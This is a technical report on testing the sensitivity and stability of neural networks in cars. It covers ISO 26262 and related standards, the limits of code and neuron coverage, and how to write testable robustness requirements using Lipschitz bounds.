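# Model sensitivity as a safety property: testing neural networks in cars with small input disturbances and injected faults

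## Why car makers must test how a network reacts to small changes

Model sensitivity is how much a neural network's output changes when its input changes. In a car, the input might be a camera image or a set of sensor readings, and the output might indicate that a pedestrian is in the lane ahead. No two images of the same pedestrian match exactly, because the sensor adds noise, dirt collects on the lens, and the camera may sit half a degree off its intended angle. If a difference that small can change the output from "pedestrian" to "empty road", the car may fail to brake. This can happen even if the network has an excellent score on its test data. Some automotive safety engineers therefore want to specify and test sensitivity as a separate property.

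The opposite property is stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. A change to the input is called a disturbance, or a "perturbation" in many papers, and can be noise, an offset, a frozen signal or blur. Fault injection means deliberately putting a fault or error into a system and comparing its behaviour with that of an undisturbed run, called the reference run. A tester who adds noise to a camera image and compares the network's outputs with and without the noise has done a small fault injection experiment on the input.

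A network can be stable without being correct. If it outputs "empty road" for every image, it is perfectly stable but useless. A good pedestrian detector has to react strongly when a distant child appears, even if the child fills only a few dozen pixels. Engineers want the output to change when a change in the input matters to the driving situation, and to stay steady otherwise. The older engineering term "robustness" covers more than stability. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), a review of testing methods for learned software, defines it as the degree to which a component functions correctly despite invalid inputs or stressful conditions. Papers on neural networks often use the word to mean only stability.

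### What a network computes

A deep neural network is a chain of layers, as Henriksson (2023), in *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, explains. Each layer consists of nodes, also known as neurons. A node multiplies every value from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a non-linear "activation function":

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

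The x are the input values, the w are the weights, b is a constant, and f is often just a rule that sets negative sums to zero. The first layer takes in the pixels or sensor readings, and the last one produces the answer. A large network in 2018 could have hundreds of millions of weights, according to Borg and colleagues, so an engineer learns very little by reading through them.

A single node with 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, shows how small changes add up. If every input changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the changes mostly cancel and the node's weighted sum typically moves by about 0.01. If every change has the same sign as its input's weight, nothing cancels and the sum moves by 1, which is 100 times as far. Random noise will practically never produce the larger shift, although each input changes by the same amount in both cases. Later layers may damp or amplify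 the shift, depending on weights that nobody chose by hand.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) distinguishes programmed components of vehicle software, which engineers or their tools write in a programming language, from components whose behaviour comes from training on data. This report calls the second kind learned components. In the usual form of training, engineers collect inputs together with the right answers. An algorithm runs the network on these examples, measures its error (the "loss") and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, many times over. The loss is computed only on these examples, so unless the engineers add disturbed copies of them or an extra term to the loss, nothing in the procedure directly limits how much the output may change between an example and inputs close to it.

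### The process that ISO 26262 prescribes

Car makers already have a procedure, ISO 26262, for showing that electronics and software are safe enough. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adapted it from the general industrial standard IEC 61508. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) limits the standard to hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds.

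For an automatic emergency brake, engineers begin by listing hazards, meaning events or states that could lead to harm, such as full braking on a motorway with nothing ahead. They judge how severe the injuries from each hazard could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. From these judgements they assign an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A, the lowest, to D, the highest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. For the others, the engineers write a safety goal, such as that the car shall not brake hard without an obstacle, and break it down into functional, technical and finally software requirements. Each requirement inherits the ASIL of its goal, which determines how rigorous development and testing must be.

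Engineers draw software development as a V. They work down the left side, refining requirements into an architecture and then into units, the smallest separately testable pieces of software. They then work up the right side, testing the units, the assembled software and finally the software's safety requirements, each against the matching description on the left. The standard rates each method as highly recommended, recommended or neither for each ASIL. Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in the standard, 34 of them at the unit level.

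For unit tests the list is short. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, who went through the 2011 edition requirement by requirement, give five methods:

- tests against the requirements
- tests of the interfaces
- fault injection
- tests of resource usage
- a "back-to-back" comparison of a design model with the finished code

To judge whether the tests suffice, engineers also measure structural coverage, the share of the program's statements, branches or conditions that the tests have exercised. ISO defines branch coverage as the percentage of control-flow branches that ran during a test. An if-statement has two branches, one for a true condition and one for a false one, so a test set that never makes the condition false misses the false branch.

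### Why a data set is not a specification

The V model works only if its left side contains a specification to test against. A specification such as "The car shall not brake hard without an obstacle" applies to an unlimited number of cases, including ones nobody has tried, while a training set contains only the cases somebody collected. Salay and Czarnecki point out that a training set is necessarily incomplete and may not represent the inputs that the car will meet. It may contain few dangerous situations, because these are rare, and conditions can change after the car is sold, so that the set no longer matches them. Training also cannot replace verification, because the algorithm fits the network to the training examples, which makes good results on them almost guaranteed.

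Engineers cannot write the missing specification because nobody has a complete rule for what counts as a pedestrian, which is why they train a network. But they can write partial rules, and Salay and colleagues give the example that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, so software can discard taller detections.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated what fraction of ISO 26262's methods remain usable when a component lacks a specification or has opaque inner workings. They gave double weight to highly recommended methods and averaged over the four ASILs. For a component with no specification but understandable inner workings, 0.50 of the verification methods and 0.52 of the testing methods remain. For a component with a specification but opaque inner workings, 0.26 of the verification methods and 0.97 of the testing methods remain. The scores depend on yes-or-no judgements by two researchers,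 so the exact values deserve little trust. The pattern is still useful: opacity barely lowers the score for testing, while the lack of a specification roughly halves it.

A stability requirement is attractive because engineers can write it without specifying what a pedestrian looks like. Salay and Czarnecki call such rules invariants and include them among the partial specifications they propose. One of their examples is that adding falling snow to an image should not change its classification.

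### Which standard covers what

A network can misread a slightly noisy image even when every multiplication runs as designed. ISO 26262 fits this case badly because nothing has broken down in the ordinary sense, so ISO has added two documents to supplement it.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or shortfalls in the performance of a system that works as built. It expressly excludes faults covered by ISO 26262. According to Henriksson, engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe, then try to shrink the unsafe groups, including the scenarios nobody has thought of yet. A small disturbance that makes a network miss a pedestrian belongs in the unknown, unsafe group until a test reveals it.

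ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies to AI elements in the vehicle, including the trained network itself. It covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors. It adapts the clauses of ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. In one of its examples, an engine controller that uses AI to tune its performance is outside the scope of ISO 21448 but within that of ISO/PAS 8800. The document is a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), not a full International Standard.

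Under this division, the noisy image is a functional insufficiency, while a memory error that flips one bit of a stored weight is a malfunction. Both can produce the same wrong output.

All three documents are due for change. As of October 2026, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still the current one. ISO lists a twelve-week ballot, dated 14 October 2026, on a draft for the next edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), a blog post from a testing and certification company, gave 2027 as the earliest publication date. The draft's scope excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, which suggests that the other two documents will still cover insufficiencies. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and has registered a second edition. ISO/PAS 8800 is also up for revision, and on 7 October 2026 ISO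 registered two parts of a full standard on the same subject. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* covers definitions, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* covers general requirements. A technical report on methods and metrics for evaluating AI safety in road vehicles has been in preparation since June 2026, according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, a project entry from the German standards institute.

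### The interview study of 2018

Years before ISO/PAS 8800, Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018) argued for testing sensitivity in cars in a three-page workshop paper, *Automotive safety and machine learning*. They wanted to find where ISO 26262 fits machine learning worst. They selected the techniques required for ASIL D from those Salay and colleagues had assessed, and sent the list to two functional safety experts they had identified at a workshop of their own research project. After both replied in writing, the researchers interviewed them separately, for 48 and 30 minutes, and reported the recommendations the two experts had in common.

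There were three such recommendations. One was to place requirements on the network's training and design, since its individual connections explain so little. Another was to design test cases more carefully and include tests of whether the network can detect inputs outside its training data. The remaining one concerned sensitivity. Henriksson and colleagues call it "irrelevant" whether a network has full branch coverage, because what matters is its sensitivity to disturbances. A slight change to the input vector should not cause "a large step response" in the output. Fault injection is also very important for machine learning, because it allows broad tests of the input domain, the set of inputs the network is meant to handle.

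"Step response" is a control engineering term for how an output changes over time after a sudden jump in the input. Here it seems to mean only that a small change in the input must not cause a large change in the output. The paper does not quantify "slightly" or "large". Setting a number for each, for named inputs and disturbances, makes this a stability requirement that a tester can check.

The rest of the paper does not entirely support these four sentences. Its table of seven techniques that need adaptation lists branch coverage, together with a stricter coverage measure for conditions, as "Covered with current tooling", which reads like approval of a measure that the text dismisses. The two statements are compatible if the experts meant that existing tools can compute coverage but that it reveals little about a network. Henriksson and colleagues do not explain this. In the same year,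 Salay and Czarnecki were more favourable to coverage. In their view, the usual metrics do not apply directly, but similar ones, such as the share of neurons that a test set activates, could serve the same purpose.

"Fault injection" also means different things in these sources. For Salay and colleagues, it meant breaking links or randomly changing weights, which changes the network but not its inputs. The 2018 paper recommends it as a way to explore inputs, which is a different experiment, and success in one does not carry over to the other. Henriksson himself later argued in his 2023 thesis that randomly corrupting a weight will not indicate robustness, because a network can have several million parameters and nobody can try enough of the combinations. His summary of the interview study in the thesis still calls for evaluating how sensitive networks are to input disturbances.

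Sensitivity has to be measured on the finished network, because a network with fixed weights can be highly sensitive to small input changes however reproducible its training was. Salay and colleagues use "instability" to mean that training the same network again may produce quite different weights. Henriksson and colleagues use the word for a network whose predictions change when its input changes slightly, but they confuse the cause by blaming the same feature of training, which is that it settles into one of many possible solutions.

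As evidence, then, the study is thin. It rests on the opinions of two people, and the researchers disturbed no network and compared no coverage figure with any failure. They call their results initial. What they offer is a set of claims precise enough to test:

- Sensitivity to disturbances matters more for the safety of a network than structural coverage does. This would be wrong if test sets with high coverage also turned out to expose unstable behaviour reliably.
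- Fault injection can probe the input domain broadly. The difficulty is size. The automotive images in Henriksson's later experiments had up to two million pixels, and any campaign visits a vanishing share of the possible inputs, so a great deal depends on which disturbances the tester picks.
- The results of such tests can support a claim that the vehicle is safe. For this the tester has to connect a change in the network's output with something the car then does on the road, and the experts in 2018 said nothing about how to make that connection.

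## Why covering the code or the neurons does not show stability

The 2018 interview study called branch coverage irrelevant for a neural network but did not explain why. Coverage measures whether a test has run a given piece of the program. This is useful to know for ordinary code, but it shows almost nothing about how a network's output responds to a small change in the input.

### What coverage shows for ordinary code

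ISO 26262 lists three structural coverage measures for software units: statement coverage, branch coverage and the strictest, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). A decision is an expression that determines which path the program takes, such as "an obstacle is ahead and the car is moving", and its conditions are the true-or-false parts. MC/DC requires tests that show each condition can change the outcome while the others stay fixed.

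Suppose a programmer types "or" instead of "and" in that decision, so that the car brakes if an obstacle is ahead or if the car is moving. Two tests, one with a moving car and an obstacle and the other with a parked car and a clear road, run both branches, and the car responds correctly each time. These tests achieve full branch coverage but miss the fault. MC/DC also requires a test with a moving car and a clear road, to show that movement alone can change the outcome. In that test the car brakes for no reason, which reveals the fault.

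Coverage works reasonably well here because programmers write a branch where they want the program to treat two groups of inputs differently. Inside one branch, the program usually treats similar inputs similarly, so a single test gives some evidence about similar inputs. That evidence is incomplete, since a line that divides by the speed can work at 50 km/h and fail at 0. Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because the tests provide no evidence about the code in a branch they never enter. The standard's remedy, which Salay and Czarnecki quote, is to add test cases or explain why the gap is acceptable.

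The program that runs a trained network has hardly any branches. It repeats the same arithmetic in each layer and runs the same lines of code for every image. The rule that sets negative sums to zero is a two-way branch, but in a layer with thousands of nodes a single image will normally produce both outcomes. One photograph can therefore give full statement and branch coverage. Sensitivity depends on the weights, which code coverage does not measure. If an engineer replaced the trained weights with random numbers, the network would become useless, but the coverage report would almost certainly stay the same.

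### A two-unit network with full coverage and a sudden jump

A network small enough to check by hand shows the problem in numbers. It has one input x between 0 and 1, and two hidden units, which are nodes between the input and the output:

h₁ = max(0, 100(x − 0.50))

h₂ = max(0, 100(x − 0.51))

y = h₁ − h₂

A tester tries x = 0 and x = 1. At x = 0 both sums are negative, so both units give 0 and the output is 0. At x = 1 the units give 50 and 49, and the output is 1. These two tests run every statement, take both branches of each maximum and switch on both hidden units. MC/DC requires no further tests, because each decision has only one condition.

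The function y = x gives the same two outputs, and a change of 0.01 in its input always changes its output by 0.01. The network's output stays at 0 until x reaches 0.50, rises to 1 by x = 0.51, and stays there because both units then grow at the same rate, which keeps their difference constant. Between 0.50 and 0.51 the slope is 100, so a disturbance of 0.01 can move the output across its whole range. If the car treated any output above 0.5 as an obstacle, a little sensor noise around x = 0.505 would make the obstacle appear and disappear.

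The tester measured coverage correctly, but coverage only shows which parts of the program or network the tests activated. Assessing stability requires comparing the outputs for two inputs that are close together, and the tester never ran such a pair.

### Counting neurons instead of statements

Software researchers recognized early that code coverage reveals little about a neural network, so they began measuring coverage of neurons instead of statements. DeepXplore, a testing tool from 2017, introduced neuron coverage, and others soon refined it. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) reviews the resulting measures. The table applies several of them to the two-unit network, assuming its training inputs ranged from 0 to 1.

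| Measure | What counts as covered | Tests needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | A neuron whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test | x = 1 is enough |
| k-multisection coverage | Each of k equal sections of the range that a neuron's output had on the training data | With k = 10, ten tests, none of them between 0.50 and 0.51 |
| Boundary coverage | A neuron output below the lowest or above the highest value seen in training | None can reach it |
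| Strong activation coverage | A neuron output above the highest value seen in training | None can reach it |
| Sign-sign coverage | A neuron that can switch a neuron in the next layer on or off while the rest of its own layer stays as it was | At least one test between 0.50 and 0.51 |

Boundary and strong activation coverage measure whether inputs drive a neuron beyond its usual range. The steep stretch here lies in the middle of that range, so these measures do not detect it.

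The k-multisection measure comes closer. With ten sections, tests at 0 and from 0.57 to 0.97 in steps of 0.05 cover every section of both units. The output is 0 at the first test and 1 at the other nine, which would also fit a function that rises evenly between inputs 0 and 0.57. With a hundred sections, full coverage requires a test between 0.505 and 0.51, because h₁ lies between 0.5 and 1 only there. Using more sections can therefore force a test in the steep stretch, but the number needed depends on how steep the network is, which is what the tester wanted to find out.

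Sign-sign coverage is the version of MC/DC that Sun and colleagues devised for networks. In the example, h₁ can be on while h₂ is off only when x lies between 0.50 and 0.51, so the measure requires a test there. If that test is at 0.505, the inputs 0, 0.505 and 1 give the outputs 0, 0.5 and 1. These are nearly the outputs of y = x, so the tester has no reason to notice that the middle input lies on a steep stretch.

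Instability is harder to detect through neuron coverage in large networks. The previous section described a neuron with 10,000 inputs whose sum changes by 1 when every input shifts by 0.01 in the least favourable direction. If its output ranged from 0 to 50 in training and that range is divided into ten equal sections, each section is 5 wide, so a shift of 1 will usually stay within a section that an earlier test has already covered. Many neurons can shift this way at once without raising the coverage figure, while their combined shifts change the next layer's output.

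### Whether coverage and robustness go together in practice

The two-unit example proves that full coverage does not guarantee stability. Coverage may still be useful, because steep stretches like this one might be rare in trained networks, or test sets with high coverage might tend to reveal them anyway. Only experiments can show whether either is true.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) reported the largest early experiment in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 image classifiers from four families of network design, using two standard data sets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They attacked each classifier with three published methods for making adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly on purpose to make the network answer wrongly. They then made three retrained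 versions of each classifier, one per method, by adding that method's examples to the original training data. This gave 100 networks, including the originals.

Dong and colleagues then computed 25 measures, eight of them for coverage. They measured robustness with two kinds of score. The CLEVER score estimates the smallest disturbance to a given input that could change its classification. The global Lipschitz constant is a worst-case limit on how much the whole network can amplify a change. The experiment took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

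The measures were compared using Kendall's rank correlation, which checks whether two measures put each pair of networks in the same order. The result is +1 if the measures always agree, −1 if they always disagree and 0 if agreement and disagreement balance. The correlation between neuron coverage and the CLEVER score ranged from −0.29 to −0.16. Leaving ties aside, the network with the higher coverage was therefore less robust by the CLEVER score in roughly 58 to 65 per cent of pairs. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. The only positive correlation between any coverage measure and any robustness score was a weak one, for strong activation coverage on CIFAR-10.

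Dong and colleagues compared different networks on a fixed test set. A test engineer has a slightly different question, which is whether a test set with higher coverage would find more weak points in a single network. The 100 networks are also not fully independent, since each original shares its design and most of its training data with three retrained versions.

The retraining results are closer to practice. Dong and colleagues found no correlation between how much adversarial examples raised a network's coverage and how much robustness the network gained from training on them, apart from a negative one for a single coverage measure on CIFAR-10. The two should rise together if coverage is a good guide. They tentatively offer two explanations. Retraining may produce in effect a new network, whereas fixing a bug leaves the rest of a program unchanged. They also suspect that the measures are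 too easy to satisfy, citing work that found adversarial examples scattered throughout the regions into which coverage measures divide a network's behaviour. Some correlations also changed with the design of the network.

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, surveyed 89 papers and found no consensus on how to evaluate a coverage measure. Among the studies that use coverage to generate test inputs, they list 36 that count the errors found but only eight that examine what the coverage guidance contributed. A tool may find many errors simply because it alters inputs in effective ways, so the error count alone does not show that the coverage measure helped.

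Neural coverage (NLC), a 2023 attempt at a better measure, uses no thresholds or sections. It measures how widely the neurons' outputs spread and how they vary together. For a single neuron, it is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, argue that NLC is not a coverage measure at all. Adding tests can lower it. If two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two tests with the values +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

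NLC's inventors proposed ignoring any test that lowers the value, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. Starting with +5 and −5 keeps all four tests and ends at 62.5, while starting with +10 and −10 discards the other two and ends at 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times, the lowest result was up to 4.22 per cent below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42 per cent below it on ImageNet, a more complex collection of photographs. NLC also has no upper limit, so testers have no set point at which to stop.

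Kim and colleagues also object to the way researchers judge such measures. Many researchers assume that a good measure must score a test set higher if it reveals more faults. But a set made up entirely of edge cases may reveal many faults and still cover little of what the network does. Kim and colleagues tested one such assumption on 101 deliberately faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them, and the same images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the original network's classification exposed 46. The difference is too small to favour either set, but it counts against the assumption that images disturbed in this way must make a weaker test.

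Ren and colleagues compared coverage with stability most directly, although on language models. They took 5,000 texts that a model had classified correctly and made copies with small changes to letters and words. One set contained copies for which the model kept its answer, and the other contained copies for which it switched to a wrong one. In one example, where the model judges whether two questions mean the same, changing "How" to "Htow" made no difference, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" reversed the answer. If coverage reflected instability, the copies that changed the answer should have raised it clearly more than those that did not.

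The harmful copies raised coverage hardly more than the harmless ones. In models that only generate text from left to right, boundary coverage rose by 21.6 percentage points with the harmless copies and 22.1 with the harmful ones. Across 33 combinations of measure and model type, the average difference was about 0.3 points. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of the 33, so coverage does reflect the errors slightly, but far too weakly for a tester to use. Nearly all of the increase came from the texts being new.

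Together with the two-unit example, these results show that high test coverage does not imply that a network is stable. They also make it unlikely that today's coverage measures correlate even loosely with stability. They do not rule out a better measure, a possibility Dong and colleagues expressly leave open. They are also inconclusive for driving, because the three experiments used digits, general photographs and text, and none tested a network with a continuous output such as a steering angle. There is now good evidence that coverage is a poor guide, which supports half of the 2018 claim that sensitivity matters more than coverage. Studies of coverage cannot establish the other half, that sensitivity is a good guide to what is dangerous on the road.

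### Where coverage remains useful

Coverage has worked better for generating tests than for judging them. Ren and colleagues started from 1,000 texts and produced 10,000 variants by swapping in synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. Random changes gave 1,589 variants that misled the model. They then had the program keep each variant that raised coverage and alter it again. The number rose only to 1,604 with plain neuron coverage, but to 1,815 with boundary coverage and to 2,045 with three measures combined, 29 per cent more than with random changes. The combined search took about 265 seconds, a modest time for these classification tasks. Coverage may not explain all of the gain, because the guided search can alter the same text repeatedly. Its variants may therefore drift further from the original, and larger changes mislead a model more easily.

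Despite their criticism, Kim and colleagues accept that NLC can guide automatic test generation. But a search for coverage can produce inputs that the network will never receive in use. They cite an earlier experiment by Harel-Canada and colleagues in which raising neuron coverage could make inputs less natural and even coincide with finding fewer faults.

The coverage requirement that Salay and Czarnecki drafted for learned components in 2018 keeps the ISO 26262 demand that engineers measure structural coverage and either add tests or justify the gap. They list neuron coverage and the adapted form of MC/DC as possible measures for networks. Any added test must meet the same requirements as the rest of the data set, so engineers could not add a bizarre image just because it activates a neuron that the other tests miss. Engineers check coverage of the input domain separately, when they verify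 the data set requirements. Input coverage is more relevant to testing stability, because it determines whether the test set contains any night scenes or distant children to which the tester can apply a disturbance.

Low coverage may also give an engineer reason to check whether a test set is too uniform, although high coverage does not prove that the data are varied. Ren and colleagues compared varied texts with sets of many slightly altered copies of a few originals. On classification tasks, the coverage figures ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 combinations of measure and model. The ranking was as expected in 30 of 33 when they varied the balance between classes of text. Kim and colleagues dispute the premise of the first comparison, because copies that look alike to a person can still produce varied behaviour inside the network. In their trial on CIFAR-10, noisy copies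 of 100 well-chosen images produced nearly the same spread of neuron outputs as the full test set, while copies of 100 images from a single cluster did not.

The ordinary software around the network still needs conventional code coverage. A car contains code that resizes the camera image, passes it to the chip that does the multiplications, discards frames that arrive too late and turns the network's scores into a list of objects. This code has real branches, and branch coverage reveals which ones the tests have never run. If no test makes the camera drop a frame, for example, the branch that handles a missing frame goes untested. A fault there could feed the network an image from half a second ago, and even a perfectly stable network would then report a pedestrian's old position.

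## Writing a stability requirement that can be tested

A tester can check for the "large step" that the experts warned of in 2018 only if the requirement states which inputs it covers, which disturbances count, how to measure their size and how far the output may move. A version that states all four, so that a given network either meets it or doesn't, might read: "In daylight, at up to 50 km/h and with a car 5 to 60 metres ahead, changing pixel values by up to 0.02 each shall not raise the estimated distance by more than 0.75 metres."

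### Choosing the inputs and measuring the disturbance

In ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on proving robustness properties of neural networks, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC, 2023) require engineers to describe the input domain by clearly defined attributes and recommend putting bounds on them. In one example, a face-capture system handles faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels and typically needs more than 70 per cent of the face to be visible. For a car, the attributes might be light level, speed and distance. Listing every possible input is impractical, since even a four-pixel colour image, with the usual 256 levels per colour, has about 8 × 10²⁸ possible versions.

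A disturbance d is a list of numbers, one per pixel or sensor reading. The usual measures of its size reduce this list to a single number, written ‖d‖. The table applies four of these measures to a greyscale image of one million pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

| Measure | How to compute it | Every pixel brighter by 0.01 | 100 white pixels turned black |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Number of values changed | 1,000,000 | 100 |
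| L1 | Sum of the changes, ignoring signs | 10,000 | 100 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | 10 | 10 |
| L∞ | Largest single change | 0.01 | 1 |

The two changes are the same size in L2, but the first is barely visible, while the second could erase a distant pedestrian in a white coat. Their L∞ sizes differ by a factor of 100. L∞ suits sensor noise, but under it a speck of dirt on one pixel can count as the largest possible disturbance.

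The choice of measure also affects the test result. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports that defending a network against changes that are small by one measure does not protect it against changes that are small by another. In one case, networks defended for L∞ were less robust by L0 than undefended ones. None of the four measures suits a tilted camera, because a slight rotation changes many pixels. A limit in degrees is better for such disturbances.

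### Local and global requirements

With δ for the largest permitted disturbance and ε for the largest permitted output change, the requirement for a network F with a numerical output, such as a distance, is:

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, then |F(x′) − F(x)| ≤ ε

For a classifier, the answer has to stay the same:

if ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ δ, then F(x′) = F(x)

The rule describes local robustness if x is one given input and x′ is any input near it, and global robustness if it has to hold for every pair x and x′ in the input domain. ISO/IEC's example of a local requirement is that an image correctly classified as a car must still be classified as a car when rotated by up to 5 degrees. Proving this for one photograph does not guarantee it for another. Global requirements are easier to write when each input has its own meaning, as in a collision avoidance system for aircraft, because engineers can then state which values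 are valid.

A classifier cannot satisfy the global rule unless it always gives the same answer. If it can give two answers, inputs on opposite sides of the boundary between them can be arbitrarily close together. Leino and colleagues, as reported by Wang and colleagues, solve this by letting the classifier refuse to answer. The inputs it refuses form a strip at least δ wide between any two classes, so inputs within δ of each other never receive different classes. In a car, other software would have to handle the refusals, for example by slowing the car. Numerical outputs do not have this problem because they can vary across their whole range without jumping.

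ISO/IEC gives two forms of a stability property. Testers use the closed form to check whether the variation stays under a threshold, and the open form to find the largest stable domain. The two-unit network from the previous section, whose output rises from 0 to 1 between inputs 0.50 and 0.51, can illustrate both.

Suppose the requirement is that an input change of up to 0.01 may change the output by at most 0.05. At x = 0.2 the network passes, because every input from 0.19 to 0.21 gives 0. It fails at every x between 0.4905 and 0.5195. This is only 2.9 per cent of the input domain, so a local test at a randomly chosen input would usually miss the failure. The network also fails the global requirement, because the inputs 0.50 and 0.51 give outputs that differ by 1, which is 20 times the limit.

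For the open form, the tester keeps the output limit of 0.05 and looks for the largest tolerable disturbance. At x = 0.2, the input can rise by 0.3005 before the output exceeds the limit. At x = 0.505, it can move by only 0.0005, which is also the largest disturbance tolerable across the whole input domain.

### The Jacobian and the Lipschitz constant

These results were easy to find because the network has one input and its graph fits on a page. For larger networks, engineers work with slopes. The Jacobian of a network at an input x is the table of its slopes there. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes when only input j changes:

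Jᵢⱼ(x) = ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ

For a small enough disturbance d, F(x + d) is approximately F(x) + J(x)d, where J(x) is the Jacobian at x. For the node in the first section with 10,000 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, the Jacobian is the list of its weights while the node is switched on. The absolute values of these weights add up to 100, so if each input changes by at most ε, the output changes by at most 100ε.

The Jacobian describes how the network behaves only very close to one input. At x = 0.495, the slope of the two-unit network is 0, which suggests perfect stability, but a disturbance of 0.01 moves the output from 0 to 0.5.

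A limit that holds everywhere requires the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number L for which

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L × ‖x′ − x‖

holds for every pair of inputs in the domain. For a network with one input and one output, L is the steepest slope anywhere, which is 100 in the example. With more inputs, its value depends on the measure of size. The node with 10,000 inputs has a constant of 100 by L∞ but only 1 by L2, so a Lipschitz constant quoted without its measure is meaningless.

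If L × δ is no larger than ε, the network meets the requirement at every input. In the example, L × δ is 100 × 0.01 = 1, far above the limit of 0.05. An L of 5 or less would have guaranteed a pass.

The exact constant of a large network is hard to compute, but multiplying the largest amplification of each layer gives a simple upper bound. In the example, the first layer can change each hidden unit by up to 100 times the change in the input. The second layer subtracts one unit from the other, so its output could change by twice as much as each unit if one rose while the other fell by the same amount. The activation function does not amplify changes, so the bound is 100 × 2 = 200. The true maximum is 100 because neither unit falls as x rises, so they never move in opposite directions, and their changes cancel when both are on.

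An engineer who relies on a bound that is too high will never miss a violation, but may be unable to confirm that a network meets the requirement. If the output limit were 1 instead of 0.05, the network would just meet it, but the bound of 200 only rules out output changes above 2. The excess also multiplies across layers, so if each of ten layers doubled the estimate unnecessarily, the bound would be 1,024 times too high.

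For a classifier, the same reasoning gives a safe radius, a size below which no disturbance can change the answer. Suppose the score for "pedestrian" is 5.0 and the next highest, for "empty road", is 3.0, so the margin is 2.0. If the margin over any other class can change by at most 40 per unit of disturbance, a disturbance must reach a size of 2.0 / 40 = 0.05 before another class can match the score for "pedestrian". This bound is easy to confuse with a bound on each score. If each score can change by up to 40 per unit, one can fall while the other rises, so the margin can shrink by 80 per unit and the radius is only 0.025.

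Wang and colleagues call such a radius a lower bound because the network may tolerate larger disturbances. If a tester found a disturbance of size 0.12 that changed the network's answer, 0.12 would be an upper bound, and the true limit would lie between the two.

Calculating the safe radius requires a proven bound on the rate of change. An estimate from sampled slopes is not enough, since the samples may miss the steepest stretch. Part 3 of the same series, a draft on statistical methods, discusses one such estimate and recommends using it only to compare networks, not as an absolute measure of robustness (ISO/IEC, 2025).

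### Deriving the output limit from the vehicle

This mathematics does not determine what δ and ε should be. ISO/IEC's draft requires engineers to set thresholds before the assessment, based on the task, the input domain, the use case and existing good practice, but leaves the calculation to them. For an emergency brake, they can work backwards from the stopping distance, as in this example with invented figures.

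Suppose the car brakes when the network estimates that the obstacle is 15 metres away. From 50 km/h, braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 12.1 metres to stop. A delay of 0.1 seconds in the software and brakes adds 1.4 metres, which leaves about 1.55 metres. If the network's estimate can be 0.8 metres too long even on undisturbed images, ε is the remaining 0.75 metres or so. The largest disturbance, δ, depends on the camera. If camera noise can change each pixel value by up to 0.02, then δ is 0.02, and the result is the requirement at the start of this section. A Lipschitz constant of 37.5 metres per unit of pixel value, measured by L∞, would guarantee it.

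The example also shows why the requirement should specify the input domain. From 60 km/h the car needs 17.4 metres to stop, so no limit on the network's output could make a 15-metre trigger safe.

The limit covers only estimates that are too long, which make the car brake late. An estimate that is too short makes the car brake early or for no reason, which is a different hazard, possibly with a different ASIL, and needs its own limit. How long an error lasts also matters. If the brake responds only after three consecutive images, a jump that lasts for one image is harmless, but a smaller error that persists for a second may not be.

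Two provisions in ISO/IEC's draft could weaken a requirement of this kind. First, engineers who set no threshold at the outset are allowed to set one during development, taking the network's baseline performance into account. The threshold may then reflect what the network already does rather than what the car needs. Second, for tests with known disturbances, the draft allows a certain share of tests to fail, whereas a single counterexample violates the formulas above. A camera that delivers 30 images a second would reach a failure rate of one in 1,000 with one failure about every 33 seconds.

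### Using human vision to set the size of the disturbance

A camera's data sheet may list its noise level, but not how much frost or blur a network should tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes basing this limit on human decisions. If a change to an image does not affect a person's decision, it should not affect the network's either.

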